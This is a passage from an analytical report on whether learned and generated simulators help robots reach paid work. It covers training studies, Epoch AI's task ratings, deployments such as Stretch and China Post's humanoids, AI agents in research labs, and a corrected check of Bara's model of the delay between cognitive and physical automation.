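Extra practice from a photograph of the test scene raised success at closing the drawer from 62% to 100%, but performance on other tasks generally fell. A robot owner could use this method to prepare a robot for one job in one place, but it wouldn't produce a general household robot.

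Later work has also found gains on real robots. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised the average success rate on four tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), two rounds of training the policy and its simulator together improved success on two tasks by 36.7% and 26.6%. These before-and-after comparisons show that practice in a learned simulator can help, but not whether it helps more than other kinds of practice.

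Google DeepMind has used its video generator Veo to test robot policies rather than train them. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), its robotics team adapted Veo 2 to robot actions and compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real attempts. The model ranked eight versions of a policy well but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved.

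The team also used an image editor to add objects to the starting picture, which let them look for dangerous behaviour without risking an accident. In one predicted video, a robot told to close a laptop closed it on a pair of scissors. The team then reproduced the behaviour with real props. Each simulated run lasted only eight seconds, people had to score the videos, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere during contact. The team suggests that methods from Genie, another Google DeepMind model, could allow runs of a minute or more.

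### Turning generated videos into training data

In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) produced demonstrations without a person steering anything. They first adapted a general video generator to recordings of the robot. Someone then photographed the robot and its surroundings and wrote an instruction, and the generator made a video of the robot carrying it out. A second network, trained on the robot's real recordings, inferred which actions would produce the movement in the video. The policy learned from the resulting pairs of images and actions.

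Adding generated videos to 10 to 25 real demonstrations per task raised average success from 37% to 46% on four humanoid tasks, from 23% to 37% on three tasks with a Franka arm, and from 21% to 46% on two tasks with a low-cost arm.

The generator learned about the humanoid from 2,884 recordings, all of the robot picking things up and putting them down. In the more important experiment, Jang and colleagues used it to generate 50 videos for each of 14 other behaviours in the same laboratory. A policy trained only on real pick-and-place data scored an average of 11% on these behaviours, and training on the generated videos raised the average to 43%. Scores after this training ranged from 10% for closing a lunchbox to 95% for watering flowers, with partial credit on some tasks. On 13 tasks in unfamiliar places, the average rose from zero to 28.5%.

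SimFoundry's multi-task policy showed no improvement on tasks outside its training data. DreamGen's policy also trained on every task it was tested on, so DreamGen doesn't solve that problem, but it supplied the training data without demonstrations of the new behaviours. With a success rate of 28.5%, the robot is still far too unreliable to be useful in a new home.

Generating one set of 240,000 videos took 1,500 processors 54 hours, or about 20 minutes of processor time per video. At an assumed $1 per processor-hour, each video costs 34 cents, less than the cost of a minute of teleoperation.

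### Whether learned simulators save robot recordings

In some of these experiments, the learned simulator used more real recordings than it replaced, so recording the demonstrations on the robot would have been quicker. Interactive World Simulator needed about 600 recordings per task, which took one person around six hours, to produce 100 simulated demonstrations. 3D World Simulator needed about 200 recordings to produce the same number.

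A simulator saves labour only if developers keep using it for more demonstrations, tests or reinforcement learning. Simulated demonstrations save less labour than they seem to, because a person still has to steer each one. Reinforcement learning removes the need for steering. The video model in *World-Gymnast* had trained on Open X-Embodiment, an existing collection of robot recordings, so practice required no new recordings. But Sharma and colleagues found that the model can't start from an image that differs too much from its training data.

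The main reply to the objection is that general video can supply most of what a simulator needs, and robot recordings can supply the rest. The best support comes from DreamGen, in which Jang and colleagues used the video generator WAN2.1 to make videos of a humanoid following instructions. GPT-4o judged whether the robot in each video had carried out the instruction. None of the videos passed before WAN2.1 was trained on recordings of the robot. After training on only 100 recordings, 72% passed with new objects, 72% with new behaviours and 48% in new surroundings.

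Results from DreamDojo are less encouraging. Gao and colleagues first trained it on 44,711 hours of first-person video of people, mostly doing everyday tasks. Unlike a robot's log, the videos don't record actions, so another network compares consecutive frames and summarises the change in 32 numbers, which are used in place of the action. They then trained the model on a smaller set of recordings from real robots.

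To measure the benefit of the human video, Gao and colleagues added it in stages and tested the model on a robot with objects and tasks copied from the largest video collection. The first 55 hours, filmed in their laboratory, reduced squared pixel error by about 7.7%. Another 829 hours brought the reduction to 9.5%, and the remaining 43,827 hours brought it only to 9.8%. Volunteers saw a larger benefit in the finished models. They preferred the smaller model's physics to that of a version without human video in 62.5% of comparisons. The starting model had already learned from general video, so these figures measure only what the human video added. They also measure how good the predictions are, not whether a robot succeeds.

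Other developers disagree about how broad the training should be. *WorldLine* (2026) begins with more than 10,000 hours of robot video without action labels and needs the scarcer labelled recordings only later. *BWM* (2026) instead adapts a general video model to one robot in one setting, because a model that covers many robots and camera positions must be larger and trained for longer. The narrow approach is cheaper for a factory where a robot repeats one job. For household robots, someone would have to pay to adapt the model again for each new setting, unless a broader model made that unnecessary.

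Several projects also repeatedly collect new data from real robots. Sharma and colleagues updated their video model with about 100 real attempts per task. *VLAW* (2026) alternates between improving the policy and improving the simulator with new recordings, and shows that this works in five categories of task. A company that already has many robots at work would collect such recordings as a by-product of normal operation, so learned simulators may help it more than they help a newcomer.

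### Cloth, rope and touch

Learned simulators have their clearest advantage where programmed physics is weakest, such as in simulating cloth. With enough recordings of towels being folded, a simulator can learn how they fold without anyone writing the equations. Policies trained entirely on output from 3D World Simulator folded a real cloth, and those trained in Interactive World Simulator handled rope and piles of small objects. DreamGen's tasks included folding towels and wiping up liquid.

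Wang, Chou and colleagues also tested whether one model could cover many soft objects. They trained 3D World Simulator on Deform360, a collection of more than 215 hours of recordings of 198 everyday objects. A planning program then used the model to compare possible movements for a real robot arm and choose the best. This method worked with a cloth, a rope, a piece of foam and a toy sloth, although neither these objects nor the arm had been in the training data. Across unfamiliar objects, the model predicted shape better than older 3D models did, but the best of the older models produced more accurate images.

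Cameras show little about force. A gripper holding a cup lightly can look the same as one about to crack it, so a model that predicts only images may miss the difference. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* describes an argument that simulated touch could transfer to real robots better than simulated vision, because touch sensors measure contact directly. It also describes a model trained on demonstrations of 450 tasks on six kinds of robot to predict both images and contact. But touch recordings are scarce, and ordinary web video contains none, so general video pretraining can't make up for the shortage.

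## What robots and software already do for pay

Companies already pay for robots that unload trailers, carry meals across town and inspect pipes on the seabed. These deployments show that companies readily adopt robots that can do the job.

### Epoch AI's ratings of 14 tasks

The most systematic review is Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (February 2026), in which Rivière and Denain rated how well robots could do 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. They picked tasks that matter economically, that use skills needed elsewhere, and that companies had demonstrated often enough to judge. For each task, they assessed the best robot of any shape on its success rate, speed relative to a person, cost, and ability to handle new objects and places. They left out robots that follow a script or that a person steers, which excludes most industrial robots now in use, such as an arm that welds the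 same joint on thousands of car frames.

Their scale has five steps:

1. Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
3. Validated in lab: robots have most of the required capabilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings.
4. Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, but in a limited area or role.
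5. Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

The table gives six of the 14 ratings.

| Task | Rating in February 2026 | Speed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick items of varying weight and fragility in a warehouse | Production deployment | Close to a person's, or faster | Over 99%, according to roboticists |
| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | About 7 km/h on wheels, up to 15 km/h on four legs | No figure; wheeled robots sometimes get stuck |
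| Sort parcels on a conveyor | Validated in lab | A quarter of a person's | About 95% in a one-hour demonstration |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 60% of a person's for napkins, a tenth or less for jeans | 99.4% for napkins, 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | About 40% slower than a person at loading a dishwasher | No robot has done the whole job |
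| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | No figure | A robot positioned planks while a person drove the screws |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least a pilot. Of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects, only warehouse picking had.

The ratings depend on how broadly Rivière and Denain define each task. DYNA Robotics had folded more than 200,000 towels for ten paying commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels met the quality standard. Rivière and Denain still rated the laundry task "validated in lab" because it also covers trousers, sheets and sweaters. A separate task called "fold towels" would have scored higher.

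Rivière and Denain conclude that transfer is the main bottleneck. In most demonstrations, developers have trained the robot for one task in one setting. A warehouse owner can design the building around such a robot, but a family can't retrain its robot whenever it buys new pans. Physical Intelligence had the best evidence of transfer in the home. Its π0.5 model, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied bedrooms in new homes, and the successor, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

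They consider speed a smaller obstacle. Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people but can work 20 hours a day, so in a day they can do 2 to 6.7 hours of human work, or 25% to 83% of an eight-hour shift. Speed matters less in a home, because nobody has to wait while the robot folds laundry.

### Deployments since February

Humanoid robots are sorting parcels in growing numbers. China Daily's *Humanoid robots introduced to Guangzhou parcel-sorting lines for 24/7 operations* (2026) reported that in August a mail centre in Guangzhou was testing eight humanoids that put small parcels onto sorting conveyors at 800 an hour. The centre wanted 1,600 an hour by the second quarter of 2027, which would nearly match a human worker. In November, Gasgoo reported a larger deployment in *45 Robotera M7 Embodied Robots Start Work at China Post in Hangzhou* (2026), and the robots' maker, ROBOTERA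 (2026), announced that its humanoids were working for China Post in eight cities in Guangdong.

By Epoch's definitions, this is a pilot deployment rather than production, because neither China Post nor ROBOTERA has published a price, an error rate or a count of how often people step in. The job is also narrower than the one Rivière and Denain defined, which includes spreading out plastic packages so a scanner can read their barcodes.

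The robots still handle a small part of the mail. Xinhua's *China's AI Robots Sort Up to 1,200 Parcels an Hour* (2026) describes a Guangzhou centre that processes about 6.5 million items a day. A robot working for 20 hours at its top speed of 1,200 parcels an hour would handle 24,000, so the centre would need about 270 robots to handle every item once.

The largest record of robots handling objects for customers is from Boston Dynamics. Its Stretch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, lifts boxes out of trailers and containers. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) reports that the fleet now unloads about 800,000 boxes a week for customers including DHL, Gap and Maersk. At that rate, the fleet takes under 40 minutes to make 3,000 attempts, the number needed to show that failures are rarer than one in 1,000.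 But Boston Dynamics has not said how many of the boxes caused trouble. People would have to deal with 8,000 boxes a week if the success rate were 99%, or 800 if it were 99.9%.

The whole fleet's 800,000 boxes a week equal the work of only about 67 people on 40-hour weeks, assuming each person unloads 300 boxes an hour, or about 133 people at 150 boxes an hour. An employee still has to bring each Stretch to the right place. A robot can reach the top of Epoch's scale long before it noticeably affects the labour market.

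Some of the larger robot deployments in the news are still plans. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO may put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids in warehouses over four years, if trials succeed.

The best recent result in homes comes from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. Salvador reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) that Figure tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. The robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials. This is a real advance in transferring skills to new homes, but few families would keep a robot that leaves almost half its tasks unfinished.

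Several start-ups are selling home robots, mostly to fold laundry. According to 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), they chose folding because it is hard enough to impress investors and customers, dropping a shirt rarely damages it, and the robot doesn't have to find its way around the house if a person brings it the clothes. Some of the robots still take several minutes per garment and may fail with unfamiliar kinds of clothing. Earlier folding machines failed because they were too expensive and unreliable. The Japanese company behind the $16,000 Laundroid filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

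Weave Robotics opened preorders in July for a robot that folds laundry and tidies rooms, at $7,999 or $449 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). Assuming a household values its time at $25 an hour, the subscription pays for itself only if the robot saves about 18 hours a month. Laundry alone is unlikely to save that much time, so the makers are also trying to teach their robots other chores.

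Physical Intelligence's models also fold laundry and pack orders for the company's partners, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), which gives no figures on volume. The company's π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on smaller, hobby-grade arms. If skills regularly carry over between robots, a company could buy new hardware without collecting all its data again.

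### What software agents do in AI laboratories

The most detailed figures for software at work come from the companies that make it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, measures how its own researchers use AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing better what to delegate, because the mix of tasks also changed.

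Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents in the same OpenAI data succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding for inference, the running of finished models.

OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day on average, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But the researchers complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop".

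Two months earlier, OpenAI had said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents could do some of these tasks and still finish only 35% of those that take four to eight hours. As with robots, when software reaches a capability depends on how reliable it has to be.

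Anthropic's index measures the share of the company's AI research and development work that its AI model Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. That share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. The index weights each task by how long it would take a person, so it comes closer than OpenAI's to the share of working hours that the automation delay refers to. However, it covers one unusual employer, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings.

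Staff at both companies differ from typical office workers because they use the newest models, work mostly in code and can fix an agent's mistakes. Benchmarks of economically valuable digital tasks cover a wider range of office work, but Epoch AI judged in February that they are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

### Why the two sets of figures don't compare

Warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, while OpenAI's agents finish less than half of their longer tasks. A robot's attempt involves one box and takes a few seconds, while an agent's is hours of work that requires many decisions, so these rates don't show that robots are ahead.

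It makes little sense to judge a robot that unloads trailers by whether it finishes each one without a single error, because a worker can pick up a fallen box in a moment. By that standard, a robot that moves each box successfully 99.9% of the time would succeed with 37% of 1,000-box trailers (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), which is below the agents' 46%. Mistakes in software tasks may be harder to fix, since one wrong assumption early on can spoil everything after it. But a company can throw away a failed software attempt and run it again, whereas a robot can't undo breaking a glass.

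Neither rate applies to all the work in its field, because people choose which tasks it covers. OpenAI's researchers delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, and warehouse owners buy robots for the jobs robots do well.

Reported success rates for household robots can differ widely. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports Stanford's finding that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. Five months later, Figure's robots failed 44% of their trials. Robots may have improved, but the tasks and standards also differ. Common benchmarks would help, but *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that robot tests take a lot of resources. In RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of policies, some teams often didn't finish their assigned evaluations.

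Adoption figures have a similar problem, because a survey that asks whether companies use AI counts one that uses a chatbot for a few letters the same as one that has handed its customer service over to AI. By the same standard, a logistics company with a single Stretch robot would count as a robot user. Wide but shallow adoption is much easier for software, which can reach every employee within days.

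Hours saved would be a better common unit, if anyone measured them properly:

net hours saved = (tasks completed × human hours per task) − human hours spent preparing, supervising and repairing

OpenAI's 5.7 agent workdays can't be used in this formula because they measure how long agents ran, including on work that failed or that nobody needed. The estimate of 67 to 133 workers for Stretch covers only the first term, because Boston Dynamics hasn't published how many hours its customers spend helping the robots. The second term, the hours people spend helping, can be large. Loki Robotics ran its office and campus cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but a person had to take over by remote control in many unusual situations.

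The figures show that software is automating longer and more varied work than robots are. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on half-day tasks more than doubled in seven months. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the most impressive robot demonstrations involve tasks that take a person several minutes at most. Human workers also do physical jobs that last hours, such as rebuilding an engine.

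### How the working robots got their skills

Generated worlds can bring robots into paid work sooner only if training in simulation is important for the robots that companies buy. The table groups some of the main examples of these robots by where their skills mostly come from.

| Source of the skill | Examples | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and hardware built for one job | Welding arms, Stretch, underwater inspection vehicles | Widespread commercial use |
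| Practice in simulation | Walking controllers for legged robots, Skild AI's models | Some commercial use of legged robots; mostly demonstrations of household and precision tasks |
| Recordings of robots or people at work | Physical Intelligence, Generalist AI, DYNA, Figure | Towel folding for pay, pilots and home trials |
| Real driving and simulation together | Driverless taxis | Paid service in several cities |

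The first row lists the robots that do the most paid work. Rivière and Denain note that companies deploy robots commercially for the simpler tasks, where purpose-built systems already work well. For the hardest tasks, every leading company now starts from a model with broad pretraining. The Toyota Research Institute compared this approach with training a separate model for each task, in 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks.

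The companies differ in what they pretrain on. Skild AI uses massive-scale simulation of many robot shapes, while Generalist AI uses real-world interaction data. Generalist reported having 270,000 hours of it in November 2025. That is about 31 years, far more than the robot datasets discussed earlier but only 0.03% of Goldberg's 100,000 years. 1X derives the actions of its humanoid robot, Neo, from a model that generates video.

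Waymo developed its driverless taxis using both road driving and simulation. By 2020, when it opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix, its cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Waymo never tried to do without either, so its record doesn't show which mattered more.

In an earlier commercial example, simulation helped produce robots that sort parcels, without any generative AI. In 2017, Goldberg's laboratory at Berkeley trained a grasping system called Dex-Net 2.0 on 6.7 million synthetic examples, which a program computed from thousands of existing 3D models. Goldberg and several colleagues then founded Ambi Robotics, whose robots now sort packages in customers' warehouses.

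### The case for real-world data

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, makes the best-known argument against relying on simulation. In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, he compares simulation, video of people and hand-held recording devices to a spork, which replaces a spoon and a fork but does neither job well. They are cheaper substitutes for data from real robots, and each works only for behaviour that looks the same in the substitute as on the robot.

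Levine expects this overlap to shrink as models improve. A powerful model can easily tell a simulated kitchen from a real one, so it may learn one behaviour for simulation and another for reality. Developers can hide the differences, for example by randomising textures or removing details from the images, but this takes away information the model could have used. He accepts substitutes for real robot data as a supplement, provided the real data is the core.

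Some results support him. In the SimFoundry experiments, training on 50 real demonstrations worked better on the harder tasks than training on all the simulated ones. Adding the simulated data to the real data helped a great deal, which is the supplementary role he describes for it. Training on real data has also achieved more than some roboticists expected. Benjie Holson, a roboticist, devised household challenges, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter, that he thought would require robots with a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he describes learning that Physical Intelligence had done them with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations.

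For most of these challenges, Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of task-specific data. At the data vendor's hourly price, nine hours of demonstrations cost $720 to $1,350. The robots succeeded only about 52% of the time, so a useful version would need more data. Still, a factory that wants a robot for one job may not save much by generating its training data. Generated worlds are more useful when a robot must handle thousands of tasks and places, because the cost of real data then multiplies.

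Figure's model completed 56% of its home trials, but a version trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed only 9%, so that dataset accounted for most of the model's success. This is strong evidence for real-world data over simulation. But Levine's essay counts video of people among the substitutes for real robot data, and data from people seems to have made a very large difference in these trials.

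Simulation researchers mainly argue that data from real robots can't grow fast enough. Skild AI says robots need trillions of examples, which nobody can collect on hardware soon, so it pretrains on simulation and human video, then adds data from real robots. Ai2's MolmoBot, which was trained only in simulation, beat π0.5 in real rooms, though different camera positions account for part of its lead.

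The vendor charges 16 to 75 times as much for an hour of human motion data as Ai2 spent on computing for an hour of simulated activity. Simulation is therefore the better purchase if a simulated hour teaches the robot more than about a sixteenth of what a real hour does, and possibly if it teaches as little as a seventy-fifth. This rough comparison leaves out the cost of building and checking the scenes, which generation reduces. It also assumes that more simulated hours can replace real ones, which Levine disputes. If a simulator gets the friction of a wet plate wrong, running it for longer won't correct the error.

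The Stanford Emerging Technology Review falls between the two. It considers simulation valuable but says that its reliability depends on calibrating it with extensive real-world data.

Goldberg has proposed another way to address the data shortage. Companies can use conventional engineering to make a robot good enough for a narrow paid job, then record data while it works. Customers pay for the robot's time, so the data costs the company little. This favours companies that already have fleets, and it could make the first useful deployment more important than the amount of simulation before it.

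Ambi has also used its fleet to test improvements. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that AI agents analysed 500 events from the company's warehouses and developed three possible fixes in about ten hours. Ambi still had to test all three on working robots, for ten days, to learn which ones helped. Two reduced throughput, and the third raised it by 4.2 packages an hour, so Ambi installed it on 30% of its American robots.

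### Why navigation came first

Robots seem to reach the market sooner when policies trained in simulation work well on real hardware. Such policies work well for getting around, and robots that do this reached customers first. They work less well for handling objects, and most robots built for that are still in laboratories. If better simulation caused the difference, better simulated kitchens should bring household robots to market.

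But the difference has other explanations. Rivière and Denain point out that small positioning errors rarely matter in navigation and that the robot has no contact forces to manage. Being 10 cm off is acceptable when a robot crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Contact makes physics hard to simulate and errors more serious on the real robot, so jobs without contact would be easier to automate even if nobody used a simulator.

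Cases where the two explanations predict different things are more informative.

Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale since 2002. The Stanford review classes the early ones as robots without AI, and they did not use policies trained in simulation. They found a large market because vacuuming tolerates mistakes, so a robot that bumps into a chair can simply turn around.

Good transfer from simulation to hardware isn't enough to make a robot widely used. Controllers trained in simulation have worked on four-legged robots for years, but these robots remain a niche product. Even the best run for only about two hours on a battery, and customers have few jobs for a machine that walks but can't do much with its surroundings.

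Driving leaves less room for error than other kinds of navigation. In 2009 Google began the self-driving project that became Waymo, which opened a public service without safety drivers 11 years later. Even with billions of simulated miles, Waymo still had to show that its cars were safe on real roads, because an error there can kill someone.

Robots already pick items in warehouses commercially, even though the work involves constant contact with objects. The warehouse owner controls the lighting, shelves and containers, and a robot can usually retry a failed grasp or call a person. Amazon's picking robot Vulcan works in an area without people, so its mistakes are unlikely to hurt anyone.

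These cases suggest that the seriousness of an error and the degree of control over the surroundings predict deployment better than the quality of simulation does. Dex-Net suggests that simulation can still help where mistakes do little harm, so generated environments should lead to paid work soonest in object-handling jobs of that kind. Laundry is one such job in the home. Because it involves cloth, learned simulators may matter more for the first household robots than generated rooms of rigid furniture.

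### Whether generated worlds have put any robot to work

None of the deployments described here can be credited to generated environments. Stretch does a narrow job with a purpose-built system, DYNA and Physical Intelligence rely mainly on data from physical robots, and Ambi's simulated grasps came from ordinary 3D models. ROBOTERA and China Post haven't explained how the sorting robots learned their job. Companies seldom publish what they train on, so some may already use generated scenes privately. The tools are also so new that a robot trained with them in 2026 might not reach customers until after that year.

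Among companies with a large fleet, Waymo comes closest to an example of paid robot work that depends on generative 3D environments. In February 2026 it announced a generative simulator, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that can produce situations its cars have almost never encountered. But Waymo had already been carrying passengers without safety drivers for years, so the simulator may improve the service or help it expand, but it didn't make the service possible.

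1X plans to deliver its Neo robot to customers. The robot's policy depends on a model that generates video to predict what the robot should do next. The robot doesn't practise in that video, so if Neo succeeds, that will be evidence more for video pretraining than for cheap training environments.

Goldberg's group has automated the building of simulators in a different way. It gave a general AI model a conventional physics engine and a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar. The model built a simulation of the task, and coding agents used the simulation to improve the robot's program before running the program on the real robot. In one trial the robot knocked the bar over, because the video didn't show how heavy the bar was. Lorica concludes that learned world models aren't always necessary for narrow industrial tasks. The method is so far only a laboratory result, but an AI-built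 simulation with ordinary physics is still a generated environment, so the method could bring generated environments into factories even if learned simulators are never used there.

A company could find out whether generated scenes help with a particular job by training two versions of a policy, one with the scenes and one without, and giving both the same paid work. Ambi's ten-day trials in its customers' warehouses show that this comparison is practical.

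## Economic models of the delay between knowledge work and physical work

If software can do office work years before robots can do physical work, people will spend those years earning their living mostly from physical jobs. Several economists have therefore built models that treat the two kinds of work separately. None of these models has a term for the cost of training environments, but one would be easy to add.

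### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described what is known as Moravec's paradox, that a one-year-old's perception and mobility are harder to reproduce in machines than an adult's reasoning. He attributed this to evolution, because animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old.

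Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, expects a skill to be hard to reproduce in machines if it is evolutionarily old and being better at it helped animals survive and breed. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, far too little to store the roughly 100 terabytes in the brain's connections, so evolution must have shaped the brain's design and way of learning rather than the skills themselves. Erdil estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, about as many as one NVIDIA H100 processor. Leading AI systems already match or exceed the brain in computing power and data, so he concludes that the brain's advantage at old skills comes from better algorithms.

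On this view, AI can make up for worse algorithms when developers can train it on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Generated worlds might supply that much physical experience if their physics is accurate enough.

Erdil predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics before plumbing, car repair and surgery. This order has held so far. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that by August 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, and AI systems had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems.

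*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. People overlook tasks that are easy for both humans and computers, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning made it much easier around 2012. The essay warns that a similar breakthrough could happen in robotics, so the paradox gives false reassurance that robots will stay far behind. Even if the paradox is right about the order, it doesn't specify how many years the delay will last.

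### Restrepo's growth model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can eventually do all valuable work. The amount of a task that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

where *L* is the human labour spent on the task, *Q* is the computing power spent on it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. If nobody knows how to automate the task, α is infinite. For physical work, Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines they need, and treats *Q* as a bundle of computing power and energy.

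He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only when the amount of that work or its price keeps rising. Food and energy production are likely examples. Other work, perhaps including live performance, is supplementary because the economy can keep growing even if the amount of it stays fixed.

Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Suppose computers design houses and people build them. As computing power grows, designs become plentiful and builders scarce, so the value of building rises until it is worth using computing power to automate building too. After that, a builder earns only the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. The wage stays above zero, but labour's share of national income falls to zero because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't.

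The timing of automation depends on whether computing power or algorithms are scarce. If computing power is scarce, firms know how to automate a task but wait until they have enough of it. If algorithms are scarce, firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how, at a date Restrepo calls *T*(ω) for task ω. Better training environments would bring that date forward for physical tasks. Restrepo doesn't model what determines these dates.

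### How Bara gets 92 years

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds Moravec's paradox to Restrepo's model by giving physical tasks a much higher α than cognitive ones. Restrepo already lets α vary across tasks, although Bara describes him as assuming the same α for all of them. Bara's additions are a specific, very large difference in α between the two kinds of work and the possibility that α stays infinite for some physical tasks, in which case people would keep a fixed share of national income indefinitely.

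In his numerical example, computing power grows exponentially, as *Q*₀e^(*gt*). The economy has fully automated a kind of work once *Q* reaches α*L*, enough to replace all the labour spent on it. Solving for the date gives

*t* = (1/*g*) ln(α*L*/*Q*₀)

Bara sets *Q*₀ at 10²² operations a year, *g* at 0.2 (about 22% growth a year) and *L* at 10⁹ hours of work a year. An hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ operations and an hour of physical work takes 10²¹. The dates are then:

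- cognitive work: 5 × ln(10²³/10²²) ≈ 11.5 years
- physical work: 5 × ln(10³⁰/10²²) ≈ 92.1 years

In the example, output depends equally on knowledge work and physical work, so labour's share of income is about half during the 80 years when machines can do only the knowledge work. It falls to zero once they can also do the physical work.

### Testing the calibration

The 92-year figure depends on a unit error. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI computing capacity as about 10²² operations per second, but his example uses 10²² operations per year as an estimate of the same capacity. The per-second figure is correct. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, that is 1.5 × 10²² operations per second.

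A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so *Q*₀ should be about 3.16 × 10²⁹ operations a year. With no other change, the date for physical work becomes

*t* = 5 × ln(10³⁰/(3.16 × 10²⁹)) ≈ 5.8 years

Bara writes that he put computing power and α on the same yearly basis to avoid inconsistent units, but he changed the unit without changing the number.

The six-year forecast is no better, because the same correction puts the date for cognitive work about 75 years in the past, around 1950, when only a handful of computers existed. Other inputs must also be wrong. For example, 10⁹ hours a year is the work of only about 500,000 full-time employees. With 500 million employees, both dates would be 34.5 years later, which puts physical work about 40 years away and cognitive work about 40 years in the past.

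These errors don't affect the delay, because *Q*₀ and *L* cancel when one date is subtracted from the other:

delay = (1/*g*) ln(α_physical/α_cognitive) = 5 × ln(10⁷) ≈ 80.6 years

The delay depends only on the growth rate and the ratio between the two values of α, and Bara's choices for both make it long. He cites 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations a second for language models and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for robots, so the ratio could be anywhere from 100 to 10 million. He uses 10 million. He cites Erdil's article for the robot figures, but it gives no figure for robots, only the whole-brain estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶.

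Computing power has also grown much faster than 22% a year. Epoch AI estimates that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that the world's total stock tripled in 2025. The table shows the delay for different ratios and growth rates.

| Computing power for physical work, relative to cognitive work | Delay at 22% growth a year | Delay at 2.5-fold growth a year |
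|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 23 years | 5 years |
| 10,000 times as much | 46 years | 10 years |
| 10 million times as much | 81 years | 18 years |

The 18-year figure is probably too low for its ratio, since it requires computing power to grow 2.5-fold every year until it is 10 million times greater. Even so, the model can't settle the timing question, because inputs from its own sources can produce any delay from 5 to 81 years.

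In the formula, a technical improvement that cuts α for physical work by a factor of *k* brings the date forward by ln(*k*)/*g*. A tenfold cut brings it forward by 11.5 years at Bara's growth rate, but by only about 2.5 years if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, because fast growth in computing power soon makes up for inefficient robots.

### What the running cost leaves out

In these models, α is the computing power a machine uses while it works. Training happens before that, so cheaper training environments don't change α, except perhaps by helping a smaller model learn the same job.

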